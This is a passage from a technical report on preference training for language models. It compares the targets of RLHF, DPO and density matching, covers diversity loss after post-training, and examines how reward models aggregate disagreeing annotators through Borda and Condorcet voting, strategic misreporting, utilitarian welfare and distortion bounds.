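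$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(y) - \log\pi(y)\big],$$

which is the average reward plus the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out its responses are. Rearranging it as before shows that the optimum is proportional to $e^{r}$, which under the Luce rule is $p^*$. So the two framings needn't disagree about the algorithm or even about the target. They lead to different policies when the reinforcement learner leaves out the entropy term, weights it differently or adds a reference model.

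Without a reference model, however, nothing keeps the policy writing natural language, so Xiao and colleagues apply their penalty only to responses that resemble natural text. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), which replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, points out that a policy can trivially increase its entropy by writing longer responses, which is another form of the problem of counting token sequences.

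Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, propose a compromise. They observe that the KL penalty does two jobs, since it rewards entropy and also rewards responses that the reference model finds probable. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each job its own weight, α for entropy and β for the reference model. The optimal policy is then

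$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{r(y)/\alpha}.$$

Setting α = β recovers the ordinary KL penalty. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the policy in the example is (0.587, 0.306, 0.107), close to $p^*$ but with a slight pull towards the reference model. (Methods that treat preference training as a game can also produce proportional policies under some conditions.)

### What DPO aims for

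DPO begins with the KL-penalised solution and works backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward for which a policy $\pi$ would be optimal:

$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z.$$

The last term cancels in any comparison, so the usual loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}\right)\right].$$

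Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding a suitable constant for each prompt puts any reward in this form. Therefore, if the policy is flexible enough and the comparisons fit a single score, DPO has the same optimum as training a reward model and then maximising the penalised reward.

What this optimum has to do with $p^*$ depends on how the annotator chooses, as Dumoulin and colleagues show. If she follows the Luce rule, the quantity $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ must equal $\log p^*$ up to a constant. Solving for the policy gives

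$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\; p^*(y)^{1/\beta}.$$

DPO then multiplies the reference model by a flattened or sharpened version of her preference distribution. It would recover $p^*$ itself only if she judged responses relative to the reference model, with the same β that the developer uses. Dumoulin and colleagues suggest this could happen if her choices express only improvements over the fluency of the original model.

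In the example with β = 1, the DPO policy is (0.46, 0.35, 0.19) under both assumptions. This policy equals her $p^*$ if she judged relative to the reference model. If she followed the Luce rule, her $p^*$ is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the DPO policy combines it with the reference model.

Dumoulin and colleagues checked the formula in a simulation. The annotator followed the Luce rule with the two-peaked distribution from their earlier experiment, and the reference model was close to a wide normal curve centred on zero. They ran DPO with β set to 1, 4 and 16, and the tuned model agreed with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,(p^*)^{1/\beta}$ each time. Raising a normal peak to the power 1/4 doubles its width, and raising it to the power 1/16 quadruples it, so as β grows the annotator's peaks flatten and the tuned model moves closer to the reference model. Like the earlier experiment, this tests only whether training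 can reach the predicted optimum.

Dumoulin and colleagues also describe a variant whose optimum is the weighted geometric mean $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,1-a}\,(p^*)^{a}$, normalised to sum to 1. With $a = 0.5$, the policy in the example is (0.40, 0.34, 0.26). As $a$ goes from 0 to 1, the policy moves from the reference model to $p^*$. DPO's β covers a different range of policies, from the reference model when β is very large to one that produces the best response every time when β is very small.

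In real data, most pairs have a single label, so the loss can also push DPO beyond this target by driving the loser's probability towards zero, whatever the value of β. A separately trained reward model has the same problem in principle, but its scores stay finite, so the second stage still has a target that gives the loser some probability. Dumoulin and colleagues mention identity preference optimisation, which uses a different loss and is designed to keep the KL penalty effective when annotators always make the same choice.

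### The targets compared

The table lists the policy that each method aims for in the example, assuming that the annotator follows the Luce rule.

| Target | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| KL penalty or DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.9985 | 0.0015 | < 0.0001 |
| KL penalty or DPO, β = 1 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| KL penalty or DPO, β = 4 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Density matching ($p^*$) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
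| Reference model, for comparison | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

No value of β gives exactly $p^*$ here. A β of 0.65 comes close, giving (0.60, 0.31, 0.09), but this is a coincidence. To match $p^*$ exactly, the reference model would have to be proportional to $(p^*)^{1-1/\beta}$. At β = 1, the reference model would have to produce every response equally often.

Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1 for both RLHF and DPO. At these values, the target raises the odds in the annotators' preferences to a power between 10 and 100. If 80% of people prefer one of two responses and the reference model produces both equally often, β = 0.1 yields a policy that gives the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time. In theory, ordinary preference training is therefore much closer to reward maximisation than to density matching, though the KL penalty still helps keep the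 policy from producing strings of random words.

### When should a model sample in proportion to preference?

Rafailov and colleagues give a clear example of why a model shouldn't match $p^*$. If half of all people believe a common misconception, developers want the model to represent that fact, but they don't want it to assert the misconception in half of its answers on the topic. A policy that matches $p^*$ would also reproduce annotators' careless errors, while a sharper policy would make them less often.

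The case in favour is strongest where several responses are equally good. Slocum and colleagues give the example of two synonyms. Someone who doesn't mind which word a writer uses will choose each about half the time, and a policy that always used the same one would be more monotonous than human writing without being any better. The same person may also ask for a story, name or joke many times and want a different one each time.

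Questions of opinion are harder. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey in which 55% of people think that raising the minimum wage is the best way to reduce income inequality, while 20%, 15% and 10% favour three other policies. If a model gives the majority's answer 99% of the time, they consider that a failure of representation. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain asking whether its customers would prefer a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish. The proportions matter here because a 90–10 split should lead to a different decision than a 20–80 split. But someone who asks only once sees only one answer, even if the model samples in perfect proportion. A response that described the range of opinion would serve both that person and the restaurant better, and a policy could give that response every time.

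For problems with a right answer, which target works better depends on how many attempts the model gets. In another example from Slocum and colleagues, 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use classical methods and 40% use coordinates, but a particular problem can be solved only with coordinates. A policy that matches these shares has a 99% chance of trying coordinates at least once in ten attempts. If the reference model uses both methods equally often, the reinforcement-learning target for β = 0.1 uses coordinates only 1.7% of the time, and that chance falls to 16%. With a single attempt, matching the shares can do worse. If classical methods solve 60% of problems and coordinates solve the other 40%, always using classical methods succeeds 60% of the time, while choosing methods in those proportions succeeds only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²).

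Slocum and colleagues tested their method by training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on HH-RLHF. Asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, the ordinary DPO model kept reusing the same doctor's name and family relationship. Soft Preference Learning produced more varied stories, with fewer garbled words than the usual remedy of sampling each token more randomly. It also helped the model solve more of the difficult mathematics problems when given many attempts. But it worked best with α between the usual β and 1, and quality fell as α approached the value that gives proportional sampling. They suspect label noise is partly responsible. Annotators disagree on 37% of comparisons in this dataset, and if much of that disagreement is random error, giving extra weight to the majority removes some of it.

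A developer can't tell from the comparisons alone whether a reward gap comes from carelessness, mild taste or disagreement, because all three can produce the same gap. Whether to sample in proportion depends on how the model will be used, so the developer has to decide separately for facts, stories and opinions.

### How much diversity do trained models lose?

Models' responses become less varied after preference training, but the formulas for the optimum explain only part of the loss. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked this loss in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They compared 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, stories and contested questions. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt and measured how much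 the responses differed in meaning.

The Think and Instruct model lines both start with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example responses, followed by DPO and then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. A third line, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

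| Model line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

Both Think and Instruct lose more diversity in supervised fine-tuning than in the two later stages together. Supervised fine-tuning uses no reward and no comparisons. It is density estimation in the ordinary sense, since the model learns to give high probability to the example texts. Think learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by just two other models, which Karouzos and colleagues consider the likely reason for its sharp loss. A policy that matches a distribution is only as varied as that distribution, so density matching doesn't guarantee variety. (Instruct started from Think's fine-tuned model and regained some of the lost diversity by training on more varied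 sources, so the two lines aren't independent.)

The reinforcement-learning results also differ from what the optimum would suggest. Think's last stage had no KL penalty, so its only objective was to maximise reward, yet diversity rose slightly. A real training run can stop far from its optimum, and when a program only checks whether an answer is correct, many different texts share the highest reward. The effect varies by task, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same kind of training reduced Instruct's diversity by 37% of the base model's.

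DPO's contribution ranges from 4% to 23%, depending on how much diversity was left for it to remove. The theory of preference targets describes DPO more directly than the other stages, but GPT models judged some of Instruct's preference pairs. The study is therefore better evidence of DPO's effect than of human annotators' preferences.

Some of the lost variety was good to lose, because a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues separated out this effect by measuring variety among correct responses only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was a loss of variety in correct responses, but on a set of programming problems only 38% remained.

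The conflict is clearest in stories. The base model's 16 stories per prompt amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones, while those of the finished Think and Instruct models amounted to about 2.6. Yet a language-model judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Each pairwise comparison covers only two texts, so its result doesn't reflect whether the winner resembles previous winners. Developers who value variety across a set of responses have to add it to the objective themselves, because a reward fitted to such comparisons doesn't include it.

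Collapse isn't inevitable either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares the variety of models' outputs with that of the texts they should imitate. The outputs can be too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the dataset. Further supervised fine-tuning can bring their variety closer to the target in both cases, as one would expect from density estimation.

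Diversity alone can't show whether a policy matches $p^*$. In the example with three responses, a policy of (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) is exactly as varied as $p^*$ but reverses the annotator's preferences. Xiao and colleagues came closer to a direct test by measuring the KL divergence between the trained policy and the distribution implied by the reward model. With standard RLHF, the divergence was 2.23 for Llama-2-7B and 1.16 for the smaller OPT-1.3B. Their entropy-based penalty, whose stated aim was to match the two distributions, still left a divergence of 1.57 and 0.68. The reward model's distribution may also differ from that of any annotator.

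## What does a single reward represent when annotators disagree?

Most preference datasets pool the choices of many people, and a distribution that explains the pooled choices may describe none of those people. Suppose half the annotators love iced coffee and half love hot coffee. The first group's preference distribution over iced, lukewarm and hot coffee is (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), and the second group's is (0.01, 0.09, 0.90). The average is (0.455, 0.09, 0.455), which describes one person who likes both extremes. Under the Luce rule, that person would pick iced over lukewarm coffee 83% of the time.

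Iced-coffee lovers pick iced over lukewarm 91% of the time and hot-coffee lovers do so 10% of the time, so a randomly drawn annotator does so about half the time. A randomly drawn annotator also picks hot over lukewarm, and iced over hot, about half the time. A Bradley-Terry model fits these choices exactly, with three almost equal rewards. If we read those rewards as a preference distribution, lukewarm coffee has a probability of 33%, although every annotator gives it 9%.

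Dumoulin and colleagues distinguish the two cases by where the averaging happens. If annotator $i$ has distribution $p_i$ and makes a share $w_i$ of the choices, a mixture of densities gives

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i(y_1)}{\sum_i w_i\,p_i(y_1) + \sum_i w_i\,p_i(y_2)},$$

while a mixture of choices gives

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{p_i(y_1)}{p_i(y_1)+p_i(y_2)}.$$

The first formula describes one person with varied tastes. Developers usually collect preference data from several people with different tastes, which is the case the second formula describes.

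### Lukewarm coffee and medium-length sentences

To see how this affects training, Dumoulin and colleagues split their earlier two-peaked annotator into two people. One liked iced coffee (the narrow peak at −2.5) and the other liked hot coffee (the wider peak at 2.5). For each pair of random temperatures, the simulation had one of them choose (the iced-coffee lover 40% of the time) without recording who chose. The researchers then trained a model as if a single annotator had followed the Luce rule. The model missed both peaks and produced lukewarm temperatures, which neither annotator liked.

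They repeated the test with sentences. The annotators were the two small language models from their length experiment, one trained only on short sentences and the other only on long ones. Both followed the length-normalised rule. In one dataset, a coin flip decided which annotator judged each pair. In the other, a single annotator judged every pair using the average of the two models' distributions.

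The model trained on the single annotator's choices learned to write both short and long sentences, but few medium-length ones. The model trained on the coin-flip data wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator's own language model did. Medium length was each annotator's second choice. The annotator who preferred short sentences chose medium over long 98% of the time, and the one who preferred long sentences chose medium over short 75% of the time.

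Both datasets combined the same two tastes in equal parts, so the different results come from whether one person held both tastes. But the annotators were synthetic and sharply opposed, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens with real annotators.

### Can a developer separate the annotators afterwards?

Dumoulin and colleagues separated the two coffee drinkers without knowing who had made each choice. They started with two copies of the model that differed slightly by random noise, and trained them together using the formula for a mixture of choices. Each copy learned one annotator's distribution. This worked because no single Luce annotator could have produced the pattern of choices across the full range of temperatures. The method failed in the sentence experiment, and it also requires knowing the number of groups in advance.

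Pooled choices sometimes don't show whether annotators disagree. In the example with three coffees, they are identical to those of a population in which everyone is almost indifferent. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per annotator can't distinguish indifference from an even split between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per annotator can, under mild conditions. Suppose each annotator compares lukewarm coffee with iced and then with hot. About 25% of almost indifferent people would pick lukewarm both times, compared with only 8% of iced-coffee and hot-coffee lovers.

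The simplest remedy is to record who made each choice and give the reward model the annotator's identity as an input. Dumoulin and colleagues suggest using age or location instead if these predict which side a person takes. Halpern and colleagues describe newer methods that fit a small set of rewards whose combined predictions match the pooled data, without first sorting annotators into groups. Developers can then train a separate policy on each reward.

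### The reward as a vote count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. In the standard pipeline, this includes the annotator's identity. It can also include the day of the week, or the instructions if some annotators are told to judge helpfulness and others harmlessness. The reward model combines choices made in all these contexts into one score per response.

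The rule it uses resembles a voting method named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in the eighteenth century. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. Dividing the points by the largest possible total gives the average probability that a random voter prefers the candidate to a random rival. For responses to a prompt, the Borda score is

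$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[P(y \succ z)\big],$$

where $P$ is the preference probability for a randomly drawn annotator and $D$ is the distribution that supplies the opponents.

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Everyone always chooses according to their ranking. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the results are as follows, with C's reward set to zero.

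| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | 0 |

A majority prefers A to each of its rivals, but B gets the highest reward. The fitted model predicts that A would beat B only 42% of the time. Xing's example showed the same kind of reversal, and here it occurs even though each person's own rankings are consistent. The second stage of training then magnifies the small gap in reward between A and B. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that produces the two equally often, the optimal policy produces B about 21 times as often as A.

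The general theorem makes two assumptions: every response has its own freely adjustable score, and every response faces opponents from the same distribution $D$. Then, at any finite minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss,

$$r(y) > r(y') \iff \mathrm{Borda}(y) > \mathrm{Borda}(y').$$

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. It builds on the fact that, at the minimum, each response's predicted win rate equals its actual one:

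$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big].$$

Let $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}[\sigma(t-r(z))]$ be the predicted win rate of a response with reward $t$. The equation becomes $\mathrm{Borda}(y) = f(r(y))$. The function $f$ is the same for every response because every response is compared with responses drawn from the same $D$ (a response compared with itself counts as a tie). It is strictly increasing because $\sigma$ is, so ranking responses by Borda score gives the same order as ranking them by reward.

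If one response wins every comparison, no finite scores minimize the loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues handle this case by adding a small penalty on the squared scores. The loss then has a single minimum at finite scores, which still rank the responses in Borda order.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation at the start of the proof to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Ford in 1957, and Daniels (1969) and Jech (1983) restated it. All of them assumed that the win probabilities came from a Bradley-Terry model. The closest early version of the theorem itself is in *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking*, by Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues (2009). Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to RLHF and showed that it covers every kind of hidden context, including disagreement between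 people.

The theorem determines only the order of the rewards, and that order can change depending on which alternatives annotators see. A real network also shares its weights across responses, so it may not reproduce the order exactly. The Borda order also doesn't always match the order of average utility.

The theorem also helps explain the lukewarm coffee. If the temperatures in the comparisons are drawn uniformly from −10 to 10, lukewarm coffee, at 0, wins 76% of its comparisons. The hot-coffee lover's favourite wins 75% and the iced-coffee lover's favourite wins 69%. Coffee at about 1.25, halfway between lukewarm and the hot-coffee lover's favourite, has the highest Borda score, 78%.

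### What changes with majority votes

If several people label the same pair, developers often keep only the majority's choice and treat the minority's as noise. In the example, A would then always beat B and C in the training data, and B would always beat C. Each win probability becomes 0 or 1, so a response's Borda score becomes the share of its rivals that it beats by majority. Ranking candidates by their number of majority wins is called the Copeland rule, and it puts A first, B second and C last.

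A is a Condorcet winner, which means a majority prefers it to each rival. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that training on majority labels always gives the highest reward to a Condorcet winner if there is one. It also gives the highest reward to any response that more than half of the annotators rank first. Ordinary training on the separate votes guarantees neither.

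Training on majority labels treats a 51% preference the same as a unanimous one. In the example, it also removes the conflicting labels that would limit the gaps between rewards, so the size of those gaps depends on regularisation and on when training stops rather than on how many annotators agreed.

Xiao and colleagues also use this result to explain why RLHF works well in practice. When each pair has only one label, each recorded preference is 0 or 1, as with majority labels, so the reward model gives the highest score to the Condorcet winner of the recorded data.

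But the response that wins in the recorded data may not be the one the population prefers. Suppose a different randomly drawn annotator labels each of the three pairs in the example. A beats both rivals with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. B beats both with probability 40%, because it always beats C and beats A 40% of the time. The other 24% of the time, the labels form a cycle. B is therefore the most likely winner, even though the majority prefers A. A network trained on many similar prompts will also average over conflicting single labels, which again produces something like the Borda score. The theorem is correct, but it's a weak explanation for RLHF's success.

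### Consistent people, cyclic majorities

Neither rule can pick a winner if the majorities form a balanced cycle. This can happen even if every annotator is consistent, as in a classic example that Xiao and colleagues use:

| Share of annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | A | B | C |
| One third | B | C | A |
| One third | C | A | B |

These rankings produce the two-thirds cycle described earlier, in which all three responses get the same reward. Majority labels don't break the tie, because each response has one majority win. Xiao and colleagues cite a result that, even with only three annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. How many responses it takes for a cycle to become likely depends on how similar the annotators' rankings are, and three annotators with identical rankings never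 produce one.

Halpern and colleagues describe an alternative, the maximal lottery, that doesn't need a score for each response. It is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average. If one response is drawn from the lottery and another from any other distribution, a random annotator is at least as likely to prefer the first as the second. In the cycle, the lottery gives each response a probability of one third. In the earlier 60–40 example, it always produces A. Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy towards this kind of target by having it compete against other policies.

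### Fair compromise or bland consensus?

Whether B should beat A in the 60–40 example is a question of values. Everyone ranks B first or second, while 40% of people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring responses with broad acceptance over those with strong but narrower support. A response that few people dislike is appealing if one model has to give everyone the same answer to a divisive question.

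Critics object that this favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. The objection is stronger for stories and jokes, where an inoffensive response may be one that nobody much enjoys. It is stronger still when each person could have had a different response, just as each of the coffee drinkers would prefer their own favourite to a shared lukewarm cup.

The Borda score doesn't consistently favour compromise, though. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses B, A, C and another ranks them C, A, B, so A is the second choice of both. Now suppose their rankings are A, B, C and C, B, A, so A is one annotator's favourite and the other's least favourite. In both cases every pair splits evenly and all three Borda scores are 0.5. A gets the same score whether it is acceptable to both annotators or divisive, because the score depends only on how often a response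 wins on average. Lukewarm coffee wins in the simulation because the comparisons include temperatures that are too cold or too hot for both annotators. When the only choices are iced, lukewarm and hot, the fact that lukewarm is a compromise has almost no effect on the rewards.

A developer can't fix this by counting the pooled comparisons differently, since the comparisons are identical in the two cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a more general limit for voting rules that award points according to a response's place in each person's ranking. Borda is essentially the only such rule that needs just the share of people who prefer each response in each pair. A rule that counted only first places, for example, would need more information about each person's ranking. Copeland's rule also needs only the pairwise shares, but the limit doesn't cover it because it doesn't award points by place.

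### When it pays to misreport

Annotators who know that their choices work like votes may have a reason to misreport their preferences. In the 60–40 example, A's supporters can help A by falsely reporting that they prefer C to B, while still truthfully choosing A over both. If a fifth of all annotators do this (a third of A's supporters), B beats C only 80% of the time and its Borda score falls from 0.7 to 0.6, equal to A's. If more do so, A gets the highest reward.

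Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that reward models share this weakness of Borda voting. An annotator gains from misreporting her preferences only if she cares about the final model and can guess how others will answer, which may not be true of a typical contractor. The incentive is clearer for a company's customers or an organised group. If they misreport, the reward summarises their reported preferences rather than their actual ones.

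Misreporting can do much more damage in theory. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators whose rewards are weighted sums of known features of a response. Each annotator can answer as if she had different weights, to steer the final policy towards what she wants. Annotators can benefit from doing this under both of the methods the paper analyses, even though these were designed for diverse preferences. For one method, the paper constructs a case where a single annotator makes the policy almost worthless to the group as a whole by feigning a strong preference about a feature that nobody, including her, cares about.

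Completely removing the incentive to lie can also make the policy worse for annotators. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that if honesty is always an annotator's best strategy, then in the worst case the policy achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average utility, where $k$ is the number of annotators. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a method that never rewards lying must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. The first fails if everyone else disagrees with that person, and the second fails if both options are bad.

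One proposed compromise fits a separate reward to each annotator and takes the median of each weight. If five annotators' weights on a feature are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the average is 4 and the median is 3. If the last annotator exaggerates her weight to 100, the average jumps to 22 but the median stays at 3. The method also allows for estimation error by choosing the policy that does best under the most pessimistic plausible weights. The possible gain from lying then shrinks as each annotator labels more pairs, if those pairs cover the possible policies well.

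This guarantee requires that the available policies can increase one feature without changing another. It also requires enough comparisons from each annotator to estimate her weights, and a record of who made each comparison.

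## Does the reward recover the population's average utility?

Developers who have to serve many people with one model often want the responses with the highest average utility, a goal economists call utilitarian welfare. If person $i$ gets utility $u_i(y)$ from response $y$, the average is $\bar u(y) = \mathbb{E}_i[u_i(y)]$. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if people could report their utilities, an ordinary least-squares fit to those reports would converge to this average. A reward model fitted to comparisons instead ranks responses by Borda score, which gives the same ranking as average utility only under certain conditions.

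One such condition restricts how people's utilities differ from the average. Let $\epsilon_i(y) = u_i(y) - \bar u(y)$ be the difference between person $i$'s utility for response $y$ and the population average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned rewards rank responses by average utility if these deviations are independent across responses, have the same distribution for each response, and can come arbitrarily close to each other for any two responses. A random person then prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ whenever $\epsilon_i(y_2) - \epsilon_i(y_1)$ is smaller than $\bar u(y_1) - \bar u(y_2)$. The probability of this is the same increasing function of the gap in average utility for every pair, so a response with a higher average is more likely to be preferred over any given alternative.

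Momentary slips of judgment may nearly meet this condition, but differences in taste or circumstances usually won't, because some responses divide people more than others, and someone who likes one formal answer will probably like another.

### A grant that few students need

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps students apply to college. The company asks customers whether they want information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would rather read something else, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less.

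For example, if 20% of students gain 10 from the information and 80% lose 1, the average gain is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant. If every student picks the response that is better for them, only 20% choose the one that mentions the grant, and its reward is log(0.2/0.8), or −1.39, relative to the one that leaves it out. If students choose with logistic noise, 41.5% pick the grant response, and its reward is still negative, at −0.34. With that reward, β = 0.1 and a reference model that mentions the grant half the time, the optimal policy mentions it 3% of the time.

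Raising the gain from 10 to 1,000 would change almost nothing, because a student who gains 10 already picks the grant response practically every time. For people who always choose what they prefer, Siththaranjan and colleagues express this as

$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_i\big[F_i(u_i(y))\big],$$

where $F_i(u)$ is the share of responses that person $i$ values less than $u$. Each person contributes a percentile instead of a utility, so nobody can contribute more than 1 however much is at stake for them. This hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that it can also be a protection, since a system that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

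The reward can rank responses incorrectly by average utility even if the majority prefers the response with the higher average in every pair. In the earlier 60–40 example, let the larger group's utilities for A, B and C be 1, 0.1 and 0, and the smaller group's be 0, 0.3 and 0.2. The averages are 0.6, 0.18 and 0.08, which matches the order of the majority preferences, but B still gets the highest reward.

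Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, found a similar discrepancy in real opinions. A Pew Research Center survey had asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. From the answers, the researchers estimated a reward for each option among Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned neither way. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward, but "Not too likely" had the highest Borda score, although it was only the second or third choice of each group. A modest change in the mix of alternatives gave another option the highest Borda score. The respondents picked from a list rather than comparing pairs, so the estimated rewards depend on the choice rule the researchers assumed.

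### Why more data doesn't solve the problem

In the grant example, one might hope to correct the reward with a better algorithm. But the comparisons themselves lack the necessary information. Consider three populations that choose between responses A and B with logistic noise:

| Population | Share who pick A | Average gain from A |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 50% | 0 |
| A third gain 3.23 from A, two thirds lose 1 | 50% | +0.41 |
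| A third lose 3.23 from A, two thirds gain 1 | 50% | −0.41 |

In the second population, the one-third of people who gain pick A 96% of the time and the others pick it 27% of the time, which averages to 50%. If each person makes one comparison, all three populations produce the same data, a series of fair coin flips. No algorithm can determine from a million such flips whether A is better than B, worse than B or equally good.

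Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this kind of impossibility for people who always pick what they prefer, and Shirali and colleagues extended it to any continuous choice curve. Halpern and colleagues explain that the curvature causes the problem. If the probability of choosing A rose linearly with the utility gained from it, averaging people's choices would also average their utilities. But the logistic curve flattens out, so the third unit of utility a person gains from A raises their probability of choosing it by less than the first.

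### How much utility can be lost?

A method that cannot recover the exact average utility might still guarantee a reasonable share of the highest average achievable. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this with distortion, a concept from voting theory. Distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that the method's policy could give a population only half the average utility of the best policy.

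Gölz and colleagues assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person follows her own Bradley-Terry model:

$$P_i(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(\eta\,(u_i(y_1) - u_i(y_2))\big).$$

$\eta$ measures how consistently people choose the response with higher utility. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, but this report uses β for the weight of the KL penalty.) If someone would pick a response with utility 0 over one with utility 1 only 1% of the time, $\eta$ is log 99, or about 4.6.

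They prove that when each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\eta) = \frac{\eta/4}{\sigma(\eta) - 1/2} = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}.$$

The first fraction divides the slope of the choice curve at zero by its average slope between utility differences of 0 and 1, so it measures how much the curve bends. At $\eta$ = 4.6, $D$ is 2.34, and the best possible guarantee is 43% of the achievable average utility.

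The proof uses a population much like the ones in the table. Let 2.3% of people value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 97.7% value the special response at 0 and everything else at 0.01. With $\eta$ = 4.6, every pair splits 50–50, so a method can only pick the special response at random, and with many responses it will almost always pick the wrong one. The special response has an average utility of 0.023, which is 2.34 times the 0.0098 of each other response.

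Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. Training on a single Bradley-Terry reward does not:

| Method | Worst-case distortion, policy unrestricted | Worst-case distortion, policy kept near the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | $D(\eta)$ | $D(\eta)$ |
| RLHF or DPO | More than $D(\eta)$, at most $D(\eta)^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $\eta$ |

For $\eta$ = 4.6, $D(\eta)^2$ is 5.5. For sharp choices, unrestricted RLHF has a worst case of at least about $\eta$, roughly twice that of Nash learning.

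The exponential loss arises when annotators compare responses unlike those the language model tends to write. With $\eta$ = 4.6, suppose 96% of people value response C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0, while the other 4% value B at 1 and the rest at 0. Nearly all the comparisons are between C and one of the other two. B beats C 4.9% of the time and A beats C 4.6% of the time, so B gets a higher reward than A, although A's average utility is 0.21 and B's is 0.04. This does no harm if the policy can produce C, because C has both the highest reward and the highest average utility. But if the reference model almost never writes C and the policy has to stay close to it, training favours B over A, and people get about a fifth of the utility A would give them. As choices get sharper, a smaller minority is enough to push B above A.

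Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this is a problem with the data more than with RLHF itself. They study a version of RLHF that clips the rewards, or limits their size. In a representative case, the distortion grows roughly in proportion to $\eta$ times the largest log ratio between a response's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the reference model. If the two distributions match, the distortion is at most a constant multiple of $\eta$, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Haghtalab co-wrote both papers, so this one is better read as refining the earlier result than as rebutting it. The result gives developers a reason to collect comparisons of text written by their own model.

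### How Nash learning works

Instead of scoring each response separately, Nash learning uses a preference model that takes a prompt and two responses, and predicts the probability $P(y \succ y')$ that a randomly drawn person prefers the first. One policy's win rate against another is then the average over their responses:

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big].$$

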